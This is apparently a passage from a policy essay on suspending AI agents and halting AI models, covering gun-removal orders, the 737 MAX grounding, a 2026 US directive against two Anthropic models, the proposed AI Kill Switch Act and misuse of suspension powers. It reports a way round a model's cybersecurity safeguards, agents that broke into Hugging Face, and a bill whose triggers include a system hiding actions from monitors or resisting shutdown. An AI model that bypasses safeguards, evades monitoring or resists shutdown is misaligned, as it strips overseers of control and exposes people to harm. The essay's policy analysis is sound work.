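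People who could petition for an order may also prefer that someone else do it. In a 2024 survey of Californians, Kravitz-Wirtz and colleagues found that 63.2% would rather have the police ask for an order against a family member than do so themselves. Some of them feared retaliation, and others expected a judge to take the police more seriously. Those who preferred to petition themselves often said that the family understood the situation better.

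An agent platform faces the same choice about naming the holder in the notice. Without the name, the principal can respond to the alleged facts but can't point out that the sister has always opposed the flat. A sensible default is to name the holder but let the reviewer, who should always know the name, withhold it if there is a real risk of retaliation.

Restoring what the order took away needs its own record. In the first year of Colorado's gun-removal law, police removed guns under a temporary order in four cases where the judge then refused the longer one. According to the files, police returned the guns in three of these cases, and criminal proceedings prevented their return in the fourth. For an agent, the equivalent record would list every key, permission and scheduled task that the suspension affected, so that the principal can check that all of them have been restored.

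The comparison with agents has limits. A judge approves an ERPO before it takes effect, whereas the sister's hold at 3:15 needs nobody's approval. Courts can also manage hearings because petitions are rare. Maryland had the highest rate in the six-state study, at only about one per 100,000 residents a month. A two-week wait for a hearing may be tolerable when the alternative is a shooting, but a household that can't pay its bills for two weeks is in serious trouble. Holds on agents need the same two stages in hours instead of days, and for most agents the second stage can't be a court hearing.

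### Proof of repair and the return to service

If the review finds a real fault, the suspension should end when the fault is fixed, not simply on a set date. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, and lifted the order in November 2020. It was the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020, *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*).

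FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists what happened in those 20 months. Working with Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels, FAA identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the crashes. Boeing then redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once. FAA tested how the new design handled failures, audited Boeing's software development process, and took the aircraft on a certification flight. Crews from four airlines tested the cockpit workload, and the public could comment on the design changes and the new pilot training.

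A separate board reviewed Boeing's fixes. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA itself, and none had been involved in certifying the original aircraft. The FAA addressed all of the board's return-to-service recommendations before lifting the order. This separation matters for agents too, because a platform that approved a faulty agent has an incentive to believe the fault was minor.

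The existing US fleet could not return to service as soon as FAA lifted the order. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on those aircraft before further flight, and airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance. FAA kept responsibility for inspecting in person each aircraft built during the grounding. Similarly, a platform might correct a fault in a model that a million households use, but each household's agent would still have its own inbox and unfinished tasks.

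For the household's agent, a return to service could go as follows:

1. The platform identifies the cause, here a false invoice that the agent accepted without checking the payee.
2. It moves the invoice out of the agent's reach and corrects anything the agent has stored in memory because of it.
3. The principal goes through the pending tasks and cancels or confirms each one. The platform marks the three completed payments as done, so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
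4. The platform issues new keys and leaves the old ones revoked.
5. It gives a copy of the agent, with no access to real money, the same invoice and a range of similar ones.
6. The agent returns in stages. It first prepares payments for the principal to approve, then makes small ones alone, and later resumes its full role.

The sister should be able to send evidence to the reviewer at any of these stages, but she shouldn't be able to veto the restart. With a veto, she could make a temporary suspension permanent by refusing to answer.

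Perez recounts that Anthropic withdrew two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026, after the US government objected to a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. It then restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1. The fix took under three weeks because it addressed one known bypass. For the same reason, it proved little about undiscovered bypasses. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders could not judge whether the repair matched the danger.

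It is harder to prove that an agent has been repaired than that an aircraft has. A language model can handle an invoice correctly once and wrongly the next time, so one successful test is weak evidence of a repair. If an agent would fail a type of test 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The platform would therefore need roughly 300 clean runs to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. The test invoices also have to resemble the ones the agent will really receive, but a fraudster will try to write an invoice unlike any in the tests.

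A computer can run 3,000 tests overnight, so an agent needn't wait 20 months. But an agent's software changes much faster than an aircraft does. If the company replaces the underlying model a week after the restart, the earlier results no longer apply to the agent paying the household's bills, and the platform has to run the tests again.

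## Public authorities' powers to halt AI systems

A government can stop a household's agent, even if nobody has complained about it, by ordering a halt to the model it runs on. A hold by a relative or a bank affects one household, but a government order can cut off all of a model's customers at once, most of whom have no part in the dispute behind it. The US government caused such a shutdown in June 2026 using export controls, since Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems.

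### What the survey of forty instruments found

Few other governments have such a law. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments, Perez found a binding stop requirement in only seven. The requirement could be a power for an authority to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt.

| Instrument | Who orders or carries out the stop | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
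| EU AI Act | The organisation using the system, for its own use; national authorities and the European Commission, for the market | A risk, or a breach of the Act |
| Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's AI law | The science minister | A breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers; the responsible state agency | A serious incident |
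| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct it |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers; regulators | A major security threat; refusal to correct faults |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licenses out the system | A customer has removed its ability to label AI content |

The figure of seven out of forty makes binding requirements look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing the same problem, and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments. Of the remaining 18, seven have a binding requirement. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so the count excludes the override that California requires in driverless cars. But several of the enacted laws are not yet in force, so the table overstates what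 an official could order today.

More seriously, only three of the seven (the EU's Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop a running system. The others provide only for suspending a service or somebody's right to use it. Under the California law, for example, the company has 96 hours to revoke the customer's licence, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

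### The European Union, Korea and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop function, but no public authority can order anyone to use it. The person overseeing the system and the deployer decide whether to stop it.

Under the Act, a bank that discovers its loan-scoring system may be harming applicants must stop using it and inform first the provider, then the national authority. Other banks can keep using the system. The authority can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling copies already in use. But the provider may have up to 15 working days to comply, which is too long in an emergency. Perez notes that the Act sets the order in which the parties notify each other but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

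The duty to act can also fall on the wrong company. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider, even though the original provider may still run the underlying model. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and give it technical access, mainly to help it show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

A household's bill-paying agent is probably not a high-risk system, but it may run on a general-purpose model. The Act separately allows the European Commission to require the provider of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

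Korea has a more direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency can therefore act without relying on the company's own view of the risk. The power would not cover the household's false invoice, because losing money is not harm to life or body.

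No company has to install a shutdown function, which weakens the law. The science minister can only recommend one, so an agency could lawfully demand a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. The law also names no lead agency, so in an emergency each agency might assume that another was dealing with it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little to fix these problems. It lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation, and it funds research into how the older law's emergency shutdown might work.

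Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require a suspension "when necessary", without waiting to see whether the company acts. Systems already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but the agency can seek their suspension sooner if it finds a risk of serious harm.

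None of the instruments in force covers the servers, chips and power supply, which are among the six places where an AI system can be stopped, so an official who can't get the developer to cooperate has no other way to stop the system.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

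According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the government, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent heard of it first. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that three calls between Anthropic and about six senior officials followed.

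After the calls failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter just after 5 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Fortune (2026), the company now needed government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

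Nationality was a poor way for the government to decide who should lose access, because a bypass that helps attackers helps American ones as much as foreign ones. The order also affected more people than it was written to cover, because the company couldn't apply it selectively. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might make the next order of this kind less disruptive, but they would require millions of people to prove their nationality first.

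#### The government's case and the company's

The administration said it acted on national security grounds because it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Digital Today reports that officials had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. The officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of trying to persuade Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

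Anthropic replied the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially end new releases of the most advanced models. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company also denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix the problem.

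The public evidence favours Anthropic in the dispute over whether the bypass was dangerous. In Anthropic's later tests, three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight models reproduced the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report. She said that the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. The security agency may have seen something that Anthropic and Moussouris missed, but the government has not published its reasoning.

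It is harder to know whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. The two sides give contradictory accounts of phone calls that have no public record. A written request stating what the government wanted fixed, and by when, would have settled this.

#### How the models came back

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. A Commerce Department testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos to a first group of users, over 100 US companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. Axios reports that the heads of several agencies gradually approved the changes. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

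The government never published the directive or its legal basis. Perez points out that an executive order from earlier that month could not have provided that basis, because it describes a voluntary system of early access and disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials still complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order.

One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and later events lend this some support. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest and without a legal order. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Both steps may improve safety, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight isn't in a strong position to refuse.

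### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an explicit power to halt AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The details here come from the July 13 draft that Lieu posted.

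#### Who is covered

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary would update these definitions every year.

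The revenue test uses past revenue, so a company could launch a powerful new model in January and remain exempt from the law until the following January. The Secretary could close this gap by treating successive models as one technology.

#### What companies must be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

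- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

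The third ability matters most to an individual principal. A company would need to be able to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as a risk, even if the only risk is a breach of the company's terms of service. The emergency power to order a suspension is narrower, because it requires a "covered incident".

#### The trigger

A covered incident is any of four things happening outside structured testing:

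- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- control is lost, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

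Only the second sets a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the fourth might cover the household's agent, since neither the developer nor the operator intended it to pay a fraudster. One false invoice could then, in theory, justify an order against the company behind the agent's model. The main protection is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

The definition is also too narrow in places, and might have excluded the two best-known AI emergencies of the summer in which the bill appeared. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the attack on Hugging Face might not have counted because it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bypass of Fable probably would not have counted either, because researchers found it by probing the model, which did what they asked, and nobody reported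 any harm.

#### The order and its review

Before ordering a halt, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The company must then preserve the model and its operating data, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department verifies compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. The Secretary reports to Congress on the determination and the actions ordered.

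The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. A request the Secretary doesn't answer within five days counts as refused. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

If the letter of June 12 had been an order under the bill, Anthropic would have had until the evening of June 14 to ask for reconsideration and until August 11 to go to court. It would have had an answer to its request by June 19, with silence counting as a refusal. This process is much clearer than a series of telephone calls, but the official who gave the order also conducts the first review, and the court has no deadline. Customers have no right to ask for review, so a household that lost its agent would depend on the company to object.

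A company that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It has a right to a hearing before it pays.

#### Where the bill stands

By early October, ten more House members, nine of them Democrats, had cosponsored the bill, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

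Other US proposals are at a similar stage. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing in November, count a Senate bill, S. 5417, and an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. Newsom issued the order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight and "advance the creation" of a kill switch, which suggests that California did not have one yet. California's existing law on advanced AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives nobody the power to halt the model. The same is true of New York's law, which takes effect in January.

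Congress may also limit what states can do. As introduced, a rival House bill called the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. A revised outline from one of its sponsors would let states keep stricter laws. Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace weaker state ones, but he opposes a federal standard that states can't exceed.

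### Would a statute prevent arbitrary stops?

Some of the strongest critics of the June directive want the government to have this kind of power. Anthropic's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that there was no real bypass, only a request to "fix this code". He still thinks that the White House needs the power to act in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked. Rep. Ted Lieu likewise says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model, in his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

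The opposing worry is that a ready-made power makes it easier to stop a model for bad reasons. Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, because the Secretary would have to find that a defined incident had occurred, consult two other officials, choose a proportionate response and defend it in court. But the definition of loss of control is loose enough to give a determined official wide discretion, and the company would stay shut down while it argued its case.

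A hostile official is a realistic concern. Bove recounts that earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no evidence that this dispute led to the June directive, but when the government gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted out of a grudge or genuine fear.

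A statute would therefore help most if it replaced the improvised powers, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not replace them. It does not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls again. An administration that could not show a covered incident could send another letter like Lutnick's, and the company would have none of the bill's rights of review. The bill also does not restrict informal pressure, which was enough to delay GPT-5.6.

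### Perez's limits on a public order

Perez would let the responsible agency order a halt when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The agency could send the order to the developer or to the companies that supply computing power, host models or connect agents to their tools. Because this power is broader than the one in the bill, Perez attaches several limits to it.

| Perez's limit | June directive | AI Kill Switch Act |
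| --- | --- | --- |
| The order states its reasons | No specific reasons given | Report to Congress, but no duty to give the company reasons |
| It names the activity to stop and spares other users | Aimed at foreign nationals; in practice stopped everyone | Action must be proportionate |
| It expires soon unless renewed | No expiry made public | No expiry |
| It says what must happen before service resumes, and who certifies it | Settled in talks afterwards | Nothing |
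| Those affected get prompt review | No formal review | Five days for the Secretary; no deadline for the court |

In June, it would have helped most if the government had stated its reasons. Anthropic could have tested the government's claim against other models within days, and the two sides could have argued about the result. Sometimes the reasons will be secret, for instance because publishing a bypass would teach people to use it. The government could then give them in confidence to the company and the reviewer, who could still check them.

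The expiry rule requires the government to act if it wants to keep an order in force. Under the bill, an order continues until the Secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it, so an agency that loses interest can leave a harmless model switched off. Perez would instead require the government to show again, at each renewal, that the order is necessary. This prevents the endless renewals that make a simple time limit useless in a household, provided that the reviewer really examines the new evidence. However, a dangerous model could return because an official missed a deadline, so the period can't be so short that the agency spends the emergency on paperwork.

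Authorities can limit a halt to part of a system only if someone has prepared a way to do so. The government could not have spared most of Fable's users in June, because nobody had built a way to separate them from the rest. Perez therefore wants the companies behind an agent to agree, before they deploy it, on a binding plan for who stops what when an order arrives.

Even a careful order will stop some agents that were doing nothing wrong. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service without AI during an interruption. A bank might, for example, still take instructions by telephone, so that principals can pay their rent when the government has switched off their agent's model.

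## How suspension powers are misused, and what deters it

If the government halts a company's model, the company can hire lawyers and put its case to the press. A household can do much less if a rival, a fraudster or an angry contractor stops its agent, and it may never find out who did it. Private misuse is also likely to be more common than government misuse, because many more people would hold the power.

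There are no good figures yet on wrongful suspensions of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from train alarms, copyright takedown notices and driverless taxis, where people can stop something immediately and are held accountable only afterwards, if at all.

### Why people misuse a stop

| Motive | Example | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prank | A visitor stops the agent to see what happens | A joke reason, or none |
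| Sabotage of a rival | A seller has a competitor's sales agent held on the busiest day of the year | The holder sells the same things |
| Extortion | Someone demands money not to suspend an agent just before a deadline | A threat to the principal, perhaps with no suspension at all |
| Disabling a guard | A fraudster gets an agent that screens payments paused | An unusual payment during the pause |
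| Retaliation | A contractor stops the agent that refused to pay a disputed bill | A recent quarrel |
| Convenience | A contact uses the emergency hold because the ordinary settings are slower | Many short holds with the same stock reason |

Any of these people might act under a false name, as the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner did. Another motive is to control a partner or relative, and this kind of misuse follows its own patterns.

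Extortion is the hardest misuse to count. If the threat works, the principal pays and the agent keeps running, so the platform has no suspension to log. A platform would learn of it mainly from complaints.

When a fraudster gets an agent that guards payments suspended, the pause may last only ten minutes, and the main damage is the payment that goes through in that time. A reviewer who looks only at how long the agent was off would think the incident trivial. Vandals have also combined a stop with another act. In 2017, people immobilised a passenger train in Auckland and tagged it with graffiti, an incident covered by the New Zealand Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Unauthorised immobilisation of passenger train, at Baldwin Avenue Station, Avondale* (2019).

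### Alarms on British trains

Passengers on Greater Anglia, a train company in the east of England, set off the emergency alarm without good reason 219 times in 2018. The Gazette (2019) reports that this delayed trains by about 4,100 minutes, an average of nearly 19 minutes per alarm.

*Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* (Holden, 2019) describes all 219 cord pulls as malicious, but the examples from Greater Anglia's head of safety sound more like convenience. Some passengers had slept through their stop, and others just wanted to get off. RailStaff reports that the company also classed most of the 89 alarms between April and early September 2021 as malicious, although 13% came from passengers who wanted help. The Guildford Dragon reports that South Western Railway's list of 176 incorrect uses includes one by an anxious passenger and one by somebody who had left luggage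 on the platform.

Both companies warn of a £1,000 penalty. That might deter a prankster, but it does nothing for an anxious passenger who sees no other way to reach the staff. Since 2017, Greater Anglia has advised passengers not to pull the alarm when someone feels unwell, but to wait for the next station, or call an ambulance if the person's life is in danger. This advice probably prevents some needless stops, but it leaves a frightened passenger to judge how ill a stranger is.

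An agent platform could reduce the misuse of suspension powers for convenience by giving people an easy way to ask a question or report a worry. That option would have to be separate from any power to stop the agent, or people might use it for everything, as hospital staff did with the milder exception to their access rules.

### False copyright notices

US copyright law gives private parties a power much like an emergency suspension. Someone who believes a website is hosting a pirated work can send it a notice, and the site must remove the material promptly or risk being held liable. The uploader can object afterwards by sending a counter-notice. Google Search received more than five billion takedown requests in 2025, up from 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*.

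Nobody knows how many copyright takedown requests are dishonest. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, found high rates of questionable requests from both software and people. In six months of requests from a public database, about 31% raised substantive questions, and 4.2% targeted material that didn't match the work in the complaint. The U.S. Copyright Office warns in its *Section 512 Report* that these figures don't measure fraud. The 31% includes requests where the disputed material was just hard to find, and some of the 4.2% pointed to a different work by the same owner.

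YouTube separates requests its reviewers judge dishonest from those they judge mistaken. Its figures for July to December 2023 cover three ways to request a video's removal.

| Tool | Likely abuse | Invalid for other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool (limited access) | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise form (limited access) | 0.00% | 1.34% |

On the public form, mistakes were about as common as abuse, so penalizing every rejected request would punish roughly as many confused people as dishonest ones. The other two rows suggest that choosing carefully who gets a power prevents much of its misuse. Some of the difference is probably due to the users themselves, since a film studio has more to lose than a member of the public. The abuse figures also include only the lies that reviewers caught, so a convincing false claim would be recorded as an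 ordinary removal.

The motives for abusing takedown notices resemble those in the table of misuse. YouTube describes people who impersonate a copyright owner, target competitors, try to remove criticism or bully other creators. At a Copyright Office hearing, a witness said that most takedown notices sent to Kindle Worlds, Amazon's fan fiction store, came from rival writers trying to get books off the list. The Office also cites *Wall Street Journal* investigations of firms that used false claims to hide unfavourable news about their clients.

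The legal remedy for false copyright notices, section 512(f) of the copyright statute, is weak. The Internet Archive, a digital library, called it "completely toothless". Someone who sends a false notice owes damages only for knowingly misrepresenting that the material infringes copyright. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*, a federal appeals court held that a sender who makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

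The Copyright Office defends the standard, arguing that a lower one could expose honest senders to lawsuits and deter legitimate notices. If Congress wants to reach careless senders too, the Office suggests it consider liability for "reckless disregard" of whether the notice is accurate. The Office also doubts that hundreds or thousands of separate lawsuits would deter the reputation firms, even with larger damages, and thinks the government would be better placed to act against them.

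A reckless-disregard standard seems a reasonable compromise for suspensions of AI agents. A sister who suspends an agent after misreading three payments at 3:15 a.m. would not be liable, but a shop that orders holds on fifty customers' agents without looking at any of their accounts would be.

#### What happens when somebody objects

A platform shouldn't treat a principal's silence as proof that a suspension was justified. YouTube's automated copyright matching system, Content ID, produced more than a billion claims in the second half of 2023, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. Many who didn't dispute a claim presumably knew they had copied something, but about two-thirds of the disputes succeeded, because the claimant either withdrew the claim or didn't answer within 30 days.

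Claimants also readily give up when continuing would mean paying for a lawsuit. After a valid counter-notice, YouTube restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has started legal action. Of the 10,698 Content ID claims that reached the stage where the claimant had to go to court in 2025, fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit, according to a copy of a TorrentFreak article on chat.macaw.me. Some claimants may have had a good case but no money for a lawyer.

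Ten business days is still long enough for a competitor to ruin a product launch by getting a video removed, even if the competitor never intended to defend the claim.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi stops when something blocks its way, so anyone in the street can suspend it. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Denver police believe one man has done this at least 30 times since Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began service there in September 2026. He blocks the cars in and throws eggs at them. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man's car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. That may point to a motive, but the police have not identified him, so it is unconfirmed.

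Prosecutors declined to charge a Denver man who has been trapping Waymos because they saw no damage and therefore no crime. Waymo puts the total cost at about $2,000, or less than $70 per incident. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) describes this as cleaning costs, which apparently leaves out the fares Waymo lost while the cars were out of service. Prosecutors are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to make him stop.

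Immobilising a driverless car does more harm when someone is inside. In San Francisco in May 2026, two vandals attacked an immobilised Waymo and shattered its windshield while a passenger sat in the front seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, and that he feared for his life. The police classed the attack as "malicious mischief".

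The passenger later asked Waymo for the car's video of the attack, and the company refused. Barmann reports that the police couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. So the passenger, who suffered most, controlled neither the video nor the decision to pursue the attackers. A household could be in the same position if only the platform could see who had stopped the household's agent, which is another reason to name the holder in the notice.

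It is unclear how often this happens. After two men stopped a passenger's taxi, Waymo called such incidents "exceedingly rare" among its 100,000 weekly trips, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The company did not say how many there had been, and it has an interest in reassuring its customers.

### When a penalty deters

Misuse pays unless the chance of a penalty times its size exceeds the gain. If a hostile holder gains G, and a penalty of size F follows with probability q, the penalty deters only when

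qF > G

Suppose a train passenger who has missed a stop can save a £40 taxi fare by pulling the alarm. If only one such passenger in a hundred pays the £1,000 fine, the expected penalty is £10, which is still less than the taxi fare. The railway would have to fine more than one in twenty-five to make the expected penalty higher than the fare. These odds are invented, and few passengers would calculate them, but they show why a large advertised fine may do little to deter misuse.

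Raising the penalty is cheaper than catching more people, but it also frightens honest holders. Let B be what an honest holder would give to have helped, and e the probability that a reviewer wrongly finds bad faith. The honest holder will act only if B > eF. A penalty that stops the hostile holder without putting off the honest one must therefore satisfy

G / q < F < B / e

Suppose a seller would gain $200 by stopping a rival's agent for an afternoon, and reviewers would penalise 20% of such stops. Deterring the seller then takes a penalty of more than $1,000. Suppose also that a friend whom the principal has named as a contact values being able to help at $50, and faces a 2% chance of being wrongly found to have misused the power. The friend will still step in if the penalty is below $2,500, so a penalty between $1,000 and $2,500 deters the seller without deterring the friend.

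If reviewers instead wrongly penalised 10% of honest holders, the upper limit would fall to $500, and no penalty could deter hostile holders without also deterring honest ones. In general, the review has to be at least G/B times as likely to penalise a hostile holder as an honest one, which is four times in this example. More accurate reviews may therefore help when a larger fine can't. The friend's decision also depends on the perceived risk, so a platform might do well to publish how rarely it penalises people who turn out to be wrong.

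Many people probably gain little from ordering a justified stop. The benefit goes mostly to the principal, while any penalty falls on the person who ordered it. None of the riders at Davis station pressed the button, even though they faced no penalty for doing so.

Penalties are least useful against fraudsters. If disabling the agent that screens payments is worth $10,000 to them, the review would have to catch them 200 times as often as it wrongly penalised a well-meaning friend in order to deter them. It is easier to remove the gain by making payments wait whenever the screening agent is off. Similarly, shorter suspensions remove the gain for a rival who needs a competitor's agent stopped all afternoon.

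The law has hardly addressed the misuse of powers to suspend AI systems. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't specify the consequences of wrongfully activating a system's stop function.

### Which penalties reach which people

| Measure | If nobody can identify the holder | If the holder has no money | Risk for honest holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | Fails | Mostly fails | A mistaken finding costs a known amount |
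| Loss of the power | Works until the person opens a new account | Works | A good contact can't help next time |
| Compensation to the principal | Fails | Fails | The bill could be very large |
| Deposit paid in advance | Works | The person can't use the power at all | People without spare cash can't help either |
| Public log | Works only if the person keeps using one name | Works | Everyone can read about a family quarrel |

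Compensation is the only one of these measures that repairs the principal's loss, but it is a poor deterrent for private holders. If a mistaken hold makes the principal lose a flat, a sister who placed it in good faith could owe thousands. A platform could pay the principal from a common fund and recover the money only from holders who acted knowingly or recklessly. The principal would then be paid even if nobody could find the holder or the holder had no money.

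Revoking the suspension power works best as a deterrent when the power belongs to named contacts. A principal has only a few, so a sister who loses her standing can't sign up again as somebody else. Revocation is less effective on a service open to anyone. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, yet likely false claims still made up more than 6% of requests through its web form in 2025, about the same share as in late 2023. The share might have been higher without the closures, but they haven't ended the problem.

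A deposit is the only measure here that costs an anonymous holder money, because the platform collects it before the stop. It is also the most likely to fail in an emergency, because somebody may have to find a bank card at three in the morning before they can stop the agent. One compromise would be to require a deposit only after a reviewer has found two of a person's holds reckless, but the platform would have to recognise that person from one hold to the next. It is safer to let complete strangers report an agent but not suspend it, since that leaves little misuse to deter.

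Firms such as shops and banks are easier to deter than private people because they have a name, money and a reason to keep their access. A platform could require a standing deposit from a firm and publish how many of its holds reviewers overturned. Publishing a private person's record would also expose the principal's affairs, and a log that only reviewers and the principal can read would usually be enough.

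### Looking for patterns

A small number of hostile people with suspension powers can account for most suspensions. Consider a hypothetical platform where 1,000 people hold these powers and 50 of them are hostile.

| Holders | Number | Suspensions each per year | Total | Share of all suspensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 50 | 12 | 600 | 76% |
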